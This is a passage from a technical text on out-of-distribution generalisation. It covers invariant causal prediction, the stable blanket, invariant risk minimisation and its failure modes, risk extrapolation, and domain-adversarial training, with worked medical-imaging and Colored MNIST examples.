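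Invariant sets can thus include effects or leave out causes. The complete set of parents, however, stays invariant under any change to the other variables' equations. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves this and extends it to the parents plus any non-descendants of the label. It also gives a converse, that an invariant set contains every parent and no descendant, but only under two further assumptions. Without one of them, an invariant set can lack some of the parents, and without the other it can include descendants. Causal features can also fail to be invariant, for example when the set of parents is incomplete.

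Subsets of the input variables work poorly for images, because no single pixel is a cause or a symptom. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, therefore define predictive invariance for any function h(X) and ask when predicting from h(X) minimises the worst-case risk. Their condition is that every domain has a modified counterpart in which the rest of the input doesn't improve the prediction from h(X). In their example, h(X) is the appearance of a dog photographed on grass. A studio could keep the dog's appearance the same by reproducing the wind and light, and make the background uninformative by replacing the grass with a green screen.

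Whether a representation meets the condition depends on which domains are possible. If photographers only find animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps predict the label, so the animal's appearance alone isn't optimal. If the possible domains include total darkness, appearance no longer has a fixed relationship with the label, so it isn't invariant.

### The stable blanket

Among several invariant sets, the best for prediction is the one with the most information about the label. If there is no hidden confounding and the label's own equation does not shift, a single set is at least as good as all the others. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call it the stable blanket. To find it in a selection diagram:

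1. Remove every child of the label whose equation shifts.
2. Remove all descendants of those children.
3. From what is left, take the label's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

The stable blanket, the predictor of Kühne and colleagues, does at least as well as the causal predictor in every domain. It lies between the parents and the Markov blanket. If no equation shifts, it is the whole Markov blanket, and if every equation except the label's may shift, it is only the parents. In the skin-cancer graph it is {GP, SE, MT}, provided MT has not shifted. In the pneumonia graph it is {F, S, H} when only the frequency of heart failure changes, and {F} when a new scanner changes how shadows appear. The scanner change also excludes heart failure because it only helped to interpret the shadow.

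With hidden confounders, there may be no single best set of features. Kostin and colleagues cite a result that d features may then have as many as 2^(d/4) maximal invariant sets (those not contained in any larger invariant set), or 1,024 for 40 features. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to graphs with hidden confounders by defining a separate "stable frontier" for each eligible part of the graph.

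An error in the graph can also make predictions worse. Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a laboratory device that shines light of adjustable colour on infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. They predicted a yes-or-no label computed from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent chose among 49 settings that altered the readings at the third position. The model that used every variable did worst when the opponent had many settings to choose from. A graph based on the device's published description, which is incomplete, gave a stable blanket containing only the colour settings. Independence tests on the data contradicted that graph. Adding a hidden common cause of all the sensors, such as background light, brought the second position's readings into the stable blanket and reduced the prediction error.

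### Invariant causal prediction

Without a graph, labelled data from several source domains can provide some of the same information. The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction, has four steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that a single regression fits all the domains, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between each domain and the rest.
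3. Accept the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level, such as 5%.
4. Output the features that belong to every accepted subset.

If no domain changes the label's own equation and no hidden variable confounds the label, there is at least a 95% probability that the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only causes of the label. The complete set of causes is invariant, so the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When the test accepts that set, the intersection cannot contain any other feature. The guarantee depends only on the test of that one set, so it does not weaken as the number of subsets grows. The amount of computation does grow, since 20 features have more than a million subsets.

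The linear example shows when the output is informative. Frailty X1 causes severity, Y = X1 + N_Y, which in turn causes brightness, X2 = Y + N2. In one scenario the second source hospital has patients who are on average two units frailer. In another, its scanner makes every image two units brighter. With enough data, the tests come out as follows:

| Subset | Frailer patients | Brighter images |
|---|---|---|
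| Empty set | rejected | accepted |
| {X1} | accepted | accepted |
| {X2} | rejected | rejected |
| {X1, X2} | accepted | rejected |
| **Intersection of accepted subsets** | **{X1}** | **empty** |

Frailer patients are more severely ill on average, which rules out the empty set. They also have more severe pneumonia at any given brightness, which rules out {X2}. The intersection of the remaining sets correctly identifies frailty as a cause. But {X1, X2} is better for prediction, since it is also invariant across these two hospitals and has half the error.

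A brighter scanner leaves the distribution of severity unchanged, so the test accepts the empty set, and the intersection of the accepted sets must be empty. The data still rule out brightness as a stable predictor. Pfister and colleagues use a version of this example to argue that, when the aim is prediction, the last step should instead average the regressions on the subsets that are both stable and highly predictive, which here leads to {X1}.

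Pfister and colleagues also analyse ERM, here a pooled regression, when the shift in brightness varies among the source hospitals with variance V. The regression puts a weight of (1 + V)/(2 + V) on frailty and 1/(2 + V) on brightness. With V = 0 both weights are one half, and with V = 8 they are 0.9 and 0.1. The more the shift varies among source hospitals, the closer pooled regression comes to the causal predictor, even without a test of invariance.

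Kostin and colleagues report that the output of invariant causal prediction is often empty or includes only a few of the causes, because the source domains are too similar or hidden variables confound the label. With a single source domain, it is always empty. To identify any cause, the method must first reject the empty set. It does so in Peters and colleagues' gene-knockout example, because the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary samples. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so the method accepts the subset containing only YPL273W. It can identify YPL273W as a cause only if every other accepted subset also contains it.

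### When the label causes the inputs

In an anticausal problem the label has no parents among the inputs, so the causal predictor gives every patient the average risk in the source domain. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, call such a predictor "vacuous". Invariant causal prediction doesn't help either. Its correct output here is the empty set, which it also returns when it has too little data. If the prevalence differs between hospitals, even the constant prediction is no longer invariant.

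In these problems, the mechanism that can stay fixed leads from the label to the features, so conditional invariance is the useful property. The shadow is conditionally invariant if the same equation, S = f_S(Y, H, N_S), holds in both hospitals and the other causes of shadows are equally common in both. The second requirement would fail if heart failure were more common at hospital B, because more patients without pneumonia would have shadows there, even though neither the scanner nor the disease had changed.

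A model with a conditionally invariant representation needs correcting only for prevalence in a new domain. At both hospitals, a shadow is four times as common among the sick as among the healthy. At hospital A the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1, so a shadow raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. At hospital B they are 1 to 3, so a shadow raises them to 4 to 3, or 57%. The prevalence at B can be estimated from its unlabelled X-rays, as in the earlier calculation. Conditional invariance is therefore well suited to UDA, where a feature that is conditionally invariant across all the source domains and the target is called a conditionally invariant component (CIC).

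Wang and Veitch show that reweighting each source example by P_target(Y)/P_source(Y) makes the source risk equal the target risk. So even without the correction, a fixed rule's target error rate always lies between its error rate among the sick and its error rate among the healthy.

### Which property suits which causal structure

Wang and Veitch's framework starts from the attributes that a model ought to ignore. Their main example is a system that examines retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the eye. The system performed very differently across 11 clinics in Thailand, and the possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. These spurious factors, Z, affect the photograph X but not the disease Y. They mislead a model only if they correlate with the disease, for instance because staff leave the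 light on for patients with poor eyesight. The framework attributes this correlation to a hidden common cause U of Z and Y, and assumes that only the distribution of U differs between domains:

P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P_0(X, Y | U) P_e(U) dU.

The ideal representation is then the most predictive one that is counterfactually invariant to Z. It can use damaged blood vessels but not the brightness of the photograph. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit these assumptions, and that counterfactual invariance implies a different distributional property in each.

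The retinopathy problem is anticausal, which implies conditional invariance. Here, that means damaged vessels are equally common among patients with the disease at every clinic.

In the "confounded descendant" family, the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. An example is predicting a disease from medical tests when patient demographics affect the results differently at each hospital. The part of the input that Z does not affect consists of exactly the label's parents, and the implied property is predictive invariance. Invariant causal prediction was designed for this case, which is the only one of the three where the best predictor on the invariant representation stays the best in every domain.

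The third family, "confounded outcome", implies marginal invariance. Wang and Veitch's example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people write differently and are also quicker to call a review helpful, and the share of upbeat people differs between books and electronics. The aspects of the text that mood does not affect have the same distribution for both products. This is a strong idealisation, since reviews of novels and of headphones differ in much more than mood. Even where marginal invariance holds, it guarantees nothing about prediction in a new domain, because the confounder U (here, mood) also affects the label directly, and the relationship between text and label can change arbitrarily.

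The implications do not hold in reverse, because a representation can have the right distributional property and still depend on the spurious factor, as the scanner mark does. Enforcing the wrong property can also do harm. If clinics differ in how common retinopathy is, a method that enforces marginal invariance will penalise the use of damaged vessels, because they are more common in clinics where the disease is more common.

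Editing the inputs is a way to pursue counterfactual invariance without knowing the graph. For example, brightening or darkening a photograph imitates a change in the lighting, and a model can be trained to give the original and the edited copies the same representation. Wang and Veitch prove that if the edits cover every possible change in Z and alter nothing else, this training recovers the ideal representation in all three families. In practice nobody can list all the spurious factors, and an edit that seems harmless may change the label. Recolouring a bird in a photograph, for example, can turn it into another species.

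There is suggestive evidence that matching the invariance property to the causal structure improves predictions. Wang and Veitch cite earlier experiments in which methods that enforce conditional invariance consistently beat methods that enforce marginal invariance. They attribute this to the anticausal structure of the benchmarks, but they offered that explanation after the results were known. They also leave open how often real shifts fit the framework, which excludes shifts in which the disease itself looks different in a new population.

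## Learning invariance from several labelled domains

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of recorded variables, so it has little to offer when the input is an image. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the representation instead of selecting variables. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs labelled data from at least two source domains and uses nothing from the target, so it is a method for domain generalisation. It looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier g is the best possible in every source domain at once:

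minimise Σ_e R_e(g ∘ Φ) over Φ and g,
subject to g ∈ argmin_g′ R_e(g′ ∘ Φ) for every source domain e.

Here g ∘ Φ is the rule that applies Φ and then g. The constraint excludes representations whose best classifier changes between source domains. Minimising the sum of the risks favours the most predictive of the remaining representations.

For squared error and cross-entropy loss, the best classifier predicts the average label given Φ(X). The constraint therefore holds when E_e[Y | Φ(X)] is the same in all source domains, for the values of Φ(X) that the domains share. This is weaker than predictive invariance because it lets the label be noisier in some domains than in others. Invariant causal prediction would reject even the true causes when the noise differs like this.

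### The linear example with two source hospitals

In the earlier model, frailty is X1, severity is Y = X1 + N_Y and brightness is X2 = γY + N2. The two source hospitals have γ = 1 and γ = 2. The best weights on (X1, X2) are 1/(1 + γ²) and γ/(1 + γ²), so they are (1/2, 1/2) at the first hospital and (1/5, 2/5) at the second. A representation that keeps both features therefore has no common best classifier. Keeping only X2 also fails, because its best weight is 2/3 at the first hospital and 4/9 at the second. When only X1 is kept, its best weight is 1 at both hospitals. If the learner must keep or drop each feature whole, keeping X1 and dropping X2 is therefore the only choice that gives a useful classifier that is optimal at both hospitals.

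But a learned representation can also mix features. The mixture (X2 − X1)/2 has a best weight of 1 at both hospitals, so it also satisfies the constraint. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, while frailty alone has an error of 1 at each hospital. Both total 2, so the IRM objective has two equally good solutions. In a target with γ = −1, however, frailty still has an error of 1, while the mixture has an error of 6.5. A third source hospital with γ = 3 would rule out the mixture, because its best weight there is 5/7.

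### The gradient penalty

The constrained problem contains a separate minimisation for each domain, which makes it hard to solve with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues show that replacing the constraint with a penalty on the distance between g and each domain's best classifier works badly. If the representation contains X2 multiplied by a tiny number c, the best classifier compensates with a huge weight. The distance therefore grows as c approaches zero and vanishes only when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent cannot reach the right answer.

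Their practical version, called IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and lets Φ(X) itself be the prediction. It then measures whether a slightly different multiplier w would reduce the risk:

minimise Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1]² } over Φ.

The averaging predictor (X1 + X2)/2 illustrates the penalty. At the hospital with γ = 1, the predictor is already optimal, so the slope is 0. At the hospital with γ = 2, multiplying the predictor by 5/7 would reduce its error, and the slope at w = 1 is 2. The penalty is therefore 4λ. With λ = 0 the method is ERM, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance.

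Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single multiplier is enough to detect every predictor that would pass the test with a linear classifier of any dimension. But the penalised problem is not convex even for linear models, so the solution can depend on where training starts.

### Colored MNIST

In the best-known test of IRM, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits a model that uses only the digit to 75% accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, but gave the opposite colour to 20% of the images in one source domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the target. Like the brightness X2, colour is an effect of the label, and it predicts the label better than the digit does in both source domains.

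| Model | Accuracy in source domains | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on uncoloured images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

A model that used only colour would score 85% in the source domains and 10% in the target, so ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM relied on it much less, although its accuracy was still slightly lower in the target than in the source domains.

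However, the comparison gave IRM an advantage. According to Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the original study chose IRM's training settings by their accuracy in all three domains, including the target, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random and trained with squared error. IRM still had clearly lower target loss than ERM. But when they selected the IRM run with the best value of the training objective, as a developer without target labels might, its target loss was notably higher than if it had predicted zero for every image.

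### Too few source domains

Invariance across the source domains is useful only if it extends to the target. For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does if the source domains are sufficiently diverse and number roughly d − r + d/r, where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps). In the hospital example, where d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives three domains. For an image with thousands of pixels, it can give thousands. They prove no such result for non-linear representations, but they report that two domains were often enough in their experiments.

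In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derive an exact threshold for the number of source domains IRM needs in a binary classification model. Some features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label in the same way in every domain. The other features are spurious, with means and variances that differ by domain. The input is an invertible mixture of all the features. When the mixture is linear and the source domains outnumber the spurious features, any useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, barring coincidences. When there are at least as many spurious features as domains, some representation uses them, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so the optimal solution to the IRM problem relies on spurious features.

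Spurious features can offset one another. Suppose two scanner artefacts, a stripe and a blur, each have independent noise of variance 1. At hospital A the stripe averages +3 in the sick and −3 in the healthy, and the blur averages +1 and −1. At hospital B the stripe averages +1 and −1, and the blur +3 and −3. Each artefact is spurious, but their sum averages +4 in the sick and −4 in the healthy at both hospitals, with variance 2. If the prevalence is also the same, the sum and the label have the same joint distribution at A and B, so no test on the source data can show that the sum is spurious.

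The sum may also be far more accurate than any genuine sign of disease. If half of the patients are sick and the genuine sign averages +1 in the sick and −1 in the healthy, with variance 1, the best rule based on it is wrong for 16% of patients. The rule based on the artefacts is wrong for 0.2%, but for 99.8% at a hospital where both artefacts reverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such purely spurious solutions exist more generally. Each source domain adds one equation for the weights on the spurious features. These equations have a solution if there are at least as many weights as equations and the features' means in the different domains are linearly independent.

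For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that drops the spurious features for inputs close to the source data and uses all features for other inputs. Its gradient penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. In a target domain far enough from the sources, it gives the same predictions as ERM for almost all inputs, and nearly all of these predictions are wrong if the correlations reverse strongly enough. The construction proves that IRM has bad near-solutions but doesn't show that training finds them. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on the source domains barely overlapping, which lets the representation memorise them.

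They also have a more hopeful result for the case where there are finitely many possible inputs and one parameter indexes the domains, such as how often colour disagrees with the label. If all probabilities are analytic functions of that parameter (so that their values on a short interval determine them everywhere), almost any two source domains are enough to determine exactly which predictors are invariant over the whole family. Continuity is not enough, even with infinitely many source domains, because the relationship may change outside the observed range.

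This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result. With finitely many inputs, there are only finitely many essentially different representations, and each spurious one passes the test only for exceptional pairs of domains. But the weights on a stripe and a blur can vary continuously, so a learner can adjust them to pass the test on whichever domains it has.

### What the gradient penalty misses

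The result for two domains applies to the original constraint, in which the classifier can be any function. IRMv1 only checks multiplication by a constant, and Kamath and colleagues show that the difference matters even for a simplified Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, digit and colour. The label is +1 or −1. The digit disagrees with it in 10% of cases in every domain, and colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two source domains and 90% in the target. The losses below are half the mean squared error, calculated for unlimited data:

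| Predictor | Colour wrong in 20% | Colour wrong in 25% | Colour wrong in 90% (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, gradient penalty must be zero | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the original constraint, the predictor outputs 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the digit. The gradient version instead predicts about ±0.96 when digit and colour agree and ±0.29 when they conflict, with the digit's sign in both cases. Taking that sign as positive, the true average label in the two source domains is 0.95 and 0.93 when digit and colour agree, and 0.38 and 0.50 when they conflict. The predictions are therefore slightly too large when they agree and too small when they conflict. These errors balance so that no single multiplier would reduce the loss in either domain, so the penalty is zero. The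 original constraint excludes this predictor because a classifier that could adjust each output separately would correct the errors by different amounts in each domain.

Additional source domains do not help as long as colour is wrong in fewer than 28% of cases in each. A larger λ does not help either, because in this example it moves the solution away from ERM's and towards even greater reliance on colour. Only the model's confidence suffers, though, since ERM and both versions of IRM give the same yes-or-no answers here. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately.

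### Choosing among invariant predictors

Even the original constraint can lead to the wrong choice when several predictors satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues give an example that can be restated with two symptoms, fever and cough, each scored −1, 0 or 1. In every domain, the average label at a given fever score is 0.3 times that score, and the same is true of cough. Each symptom alone therefore gives an invariant predictor, but no predictor that combines the two is invariant. Each fever score occurs a third of the time in every domain, so the fever predictor always has a loss of 0.47. The frequency of non-zero cough scores varies by domain, and the cough predictor's loss ranges from just above 0.455, when nearly all scores are non-zero, to almost 0.5, when nearly all are zero. If the source domains have many non-zero cough scores, IRM selects the cough predictor, although the fever predictor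 has a lower worst-case loss.

Requiring the joint distribution of prediction and label to be the same in every domain would have selected fever, but no predictor can meet that requirement when prevalence differs between domains.

Sampling error in finite datasets can also make IRM fail. With three source domains in which colour predicts the wrong label in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases and the digit does so in 25%, both versions of IRM find the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues then changed these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. When the gradient version's penalty was required to be zero, the only predictor it allowed was one that always outputs 0. λ must therefore be large enough to discourage spurious features but not so large that the model fits the sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to set it.

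### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues proposed an alternative, risk extrapolation, in 2020. It adds the variance of the risks across source domains to the training loss, and so aims for equal risk instead of a common best classifier. In the linear example with sources γ = 1 and γ = 2, the two methods fail in different ways:

| Predictor | Error at γ = 1 | Error at γ = 2 | Error at γ = −1 (target) | Zero IRM penalty | Equal source risks |
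|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 X1 + 0.4 X2 (ERM) | 0.56 | 0.24 | 3.12 | no | no |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | no | yes |
| (X2 − X1)/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.50 | yes | no |
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |

With a heavy penalty, risk extrapolation selects the averaging predictor, whose error happens to be the same at both source hospitals and is half the causal predictor's. In the target, the averaging predictor does slightly worse than ERM. Requiring both properties would leave only the predictor that uses frailty and the useless one that predicts zero for everybody. A third source with γ = 3 would also show that the averaging predictor's error is not the same everywhere, since it is 1.5 there.

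Risk extrapolation can also penalise a good representation, such as frailty in the earlier example where one hospital had more frail patients. It does not penalise the sum of the stripe and the blur, because that sum has equal risks at both source hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their negative results to this method and several other successors of IRM.

### When IRM should beat ERM

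In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare ERM and IRM under different types of shift. Under covariate shift, both methods arrive at the same predictor with unlimited data, because P(Y | X) is already stable. They also prove that the two methods need similar amounts of data to approach that predictor.

The case for IRM is stronger when the input contains effects of the label or features that share a hidden cause with the label. ERM then keeps using these features however much data it is trained on. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial models, IRM comes close to the invariant predictor with a finite sample. The guarantee requires on the order of n^p domains for n input features and a polynomial of degree p, so it is consistent with the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues for small numbers of domains.

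Ahuja and colleagues tested this with four versions of Colored MNIST. In three, colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both, and IRM did much better than ERM in the target domain. In the fourth, colour and label were associated only because images were selected in a way that produced covariate shift, and neither method was clearly better.

This distinction may explain some of ERM's success on ordinary image collections. People usually label photographs by looking at them, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect the relationship between image and label to be stable if annotators everywhere apply the same standards. They would expect IRM to help more in anticausal problems, such as X-rays labelled by biopsy. This suggests where a developer might try IRM, but the shift must still fit one of the theory's models, and the source domains must differ enough to reveal it.

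### Computational hardness

Better algorithms probably cannot remove all of these difficulties. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression weights in two domains, even for a learner that knows the exact variances and covariances of all the features and the label in both. Their proof translates into this problem the question of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would therefore give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

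The problem remains hard even when the data determine the invariant predictor uniquely, and settling for an approximation does not make it easy. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, a simple penalty on the size of the weights gives good predictions quickly under mild conditions. Gu and colleagues show that no comparably fast method can work for invariance in general, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. Their result concerns the worst case over all possible pairs of domains, so the problem may be much easier for a particular pair of hospitals.

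They also propose a method for easier cases. It minimises the pooled squared error plus λ Σ_j w_j |b_j|, where b_j is the weight on feature j and w_j is an upper bound on how much including that feature makes predictions vary between domains. The penalty is therefore heavier on unstable features. Setting λ = 0 gives pooled regression, and a large λ gives the invariant predictor if the variables have enough low-dimensional structure. Intermediate values give up some robustness for accuracy.

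### Conditions for success with few domains

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ignore computational limits and assume unlimited data from each of a few source domains. Their goal is a predictor that is optimal in every possible domain, and they identify two necessary conditions for finding one. The predictor must be optimal in every source domain, and its representation must retain all the information in the input about the invariant features, because no classifier can recover information that the representation has discarded.

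Optimality in the source domains becomes sufficient when combined with any one of three further conditions:

- The representation depends only on the invariant features.
- The source domains cover every combination of invariant and spurious features.
- The predictor stays optimal under all changes to the input that leave the invariant features alone.

Nobody can verify these sufficient conditions from a few source domains. Training methods can only encourage them, and may violate a necessary condition by doing so. For example, risk extrapolation can make a model suboptimal in some source domains to equalise the risks. Vuong and colleagues find no such conflict in IRM, but little advantage over ERM when there are few domains.

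Methods that compress the representation to remove spurious information may also discard invariant information. In a test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Vuong and colleagues raised the strength of the compression from 1 to 100. Accuracy in the unseen domain fell from 88.1% to 75.8% on average, and from 82.6% to 44.1% when that domain was sketches. They recommend combining several models, since different models are likely to retain different parts of the invariant information.

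The account requires the invariant features to contain all the information the input has about the label. This restrictive assumption excludes Colored MNIST, where colour adds information because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit. It also excludes the linear example, in which no predictor is optimal in every domain.

### Sharing the wrong optimum

An optimum shared across domains is useful only if it is an optimum for prediction. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*. Maximal coding rate reduction trains a representation to spread out the whole data set while keeping each class compact, ideally with each class in its own direction at right angles to the others. They trained a network this way on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which 95% of the training images of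 waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of the training images of landbirds have land backgrounds. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, the network classified 46.8% correctly overall, and only 10.9% of the waterbirds on land.

To explain such failures, they analyse a model with one feature that always equals the label and a background that disagrees with the label at a rate δ. When δ is small, a representation based only on the background comes close to the best possible coding score. The score is the same at δ = 1% and δ = 99%, because the classes are equally well separated. But a classifier trained at δ = 1% has an error of 99% at δ = 99%, because it assigns the wrong label to each background group.

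Zhou and colleagues then add a requirement, modelled on IRM, that a single linear transformation of the representation must give the best coding score in every source domain. The background representation still meets this requirement for any δ, because keeping its two groups at right angles is always optimal. But IRM would rule out this representation if δ differed between the source domains, because the average label given the background would also differ.

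The result covers representations that are nearly optimal. When 0 < δ < 1 in the source domains, every representation with exactly the best coding score allows perfect prediction in the target. Zhou and colleagues do not establish whether gradient descent would find a nearly optimal representation or an exactly optimal one.

Suppose that two domains have the same label frequencies p_y and that the distribution of the representation within each class y differs between them by at most ρ_y in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The error of any fixed classifier on the representation then differs by at most Σ_y p_y ρ_y, so prediction is stable when every ρ_y is small. Requiring small within-class differences is an approximate form of conditional invariance. Colored MNIST has equal label frequencies in all its domains, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge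 that matching the distribution of the representation given the label could in principle solve it as well as IRM does.

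## Why matching source and target features is not enough

IRM and its successors need labels from several source domains. A developer doing UDA may have labels from only one hospital, but also has many undiagnosed X-rays from the target hospital. The standard way to use these X-rays is to train a representation that classifies the source data well and has the same distribution in source and target. Developers hope that if nothing in the representation reveals which hospital an X-ray came from, a rule that works at one hospital will work at the other. In the terms used earlier, this training enforces marginal invariance.

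### Training against a domain classifier

The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has a representation Φ, a label classifier g, and a domain classifier c that guesses from Φ(X) whether an input came from the source or the target. Training seeks

min over Φ and g, max over c, of R_S(g ∘ Φ) − λ · L(c ∘ Φ),

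where R_S is the source risk and L is the domain classifier's loss on inputs from both domains. The domain classifier's weights move to reduce L, while the representation's weights move to increase L and to reduce the diagnostic error.

A "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the domain classifier lets both happen in one ordinary training run. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient, which tells each weight which way to move, by −1. In image experiments, Ganin and colleagues gradually raised λ, the weight on this reversed gradient, from 0 to 1, so that the domain classifier had little influence while its predictions were still poor. The developer discards the domain classifier after training.

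They also tested DANN on Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, using 2,000 labelled reviews of one kind and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another. DANN beat the same network without a domain classifier on nine of the twelve pairs, but the average accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. When both networks started from features learned by a separate unsupervised method, the average rose from 80.3% to 81.3%.

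Other methods replace the domain classifier with a direct measure of the distance between the two distributions, such as the difference between their means and covariances. Wu and colleagues call the whole family domain invariant projection (DIP).

### The bound that motivates alignment

The theoretical case for DANN rests on a bound on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove it for yes-or-no labels and any class of rules:

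R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + J.

R_T(h) and R_S(h) are the error rates of rule h in the target and the source. J, the lowest joint error, is the smallest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that any single rule in the class achieves. d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target.

The proof has three steps. Let h* be the rule with the lowest joint error.

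1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. So R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source.
3. In the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = J.

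The learner can estimate R_S from source labels and d from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the best domain classifier when both domains supply the same number of inputs. This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network identified the hospital almost perfectly, so the distance between those X-rays would be close to 2.

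Estimating J requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small J as the relevant case for adaptation, because if no rule does well in both domains, we can't expect training on the source to produce a good target rule. If the inputs and the class of rules are fixed, training cannot change J. But when the network also learns the representation Φ, the relevant J is the lowest joint error of any rule that uses Φ(X), which depends on Φ. DANN's objective contains stand-ins for the first two terms of the bound but not for the third, J.

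The Amazon experiments already suggest that distance alone is a poor guide. The unsupervised features made the product categories easier to tell apart than the raw text did, so d grew, yet they raised the plain network's average accuracy by about four points. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory, though strictly it doesn't, because the bound is only an upper limit.

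### A perfect alignment that reverses every label

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which d falls to zero and J rises to its maximum. The input is a single number x. In the source, x is uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 if x is above −0.5. In the target, x is uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 if x is below 1.5. The rule "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both domains.

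A representation that maps each source input x to x + 1 and each target input x to x − 1 makes both domains uniform on (0, 1), so no domain classifier can distinguish them.

| Domain | x | Label | Φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Source | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Target | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The two domains have opposite labels at every value of Φ(x), so any prediction a classifier makes from Φ(x) is wrong in exactly one of them. Its source and target error rates therefore sum to 1. A classifier that predicts 1 when Φ(x) is above 0.5 has an error rate of 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Raising the threshold to 0.7 changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and always predicting 1 gives 0.5 in each.

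Mapping target inputs to 2 − x instead would have worked. Both domains are again uniform on (0, 1), but 1.2 now goes to 0.8 and 1.8 to 0.2, so the labels agree. The table below compares the terms of the bound for rules that predict 1 inside some interval. The last column gives the target error of rules that make no source errors.

| Representation of target inputs | d | J | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
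|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| x − 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first alignment does not change the bound, because J rises by as much as d falls. Both alignments are perfect under DANN's objective, so the network's architecture and starting weights determine which one training finds.

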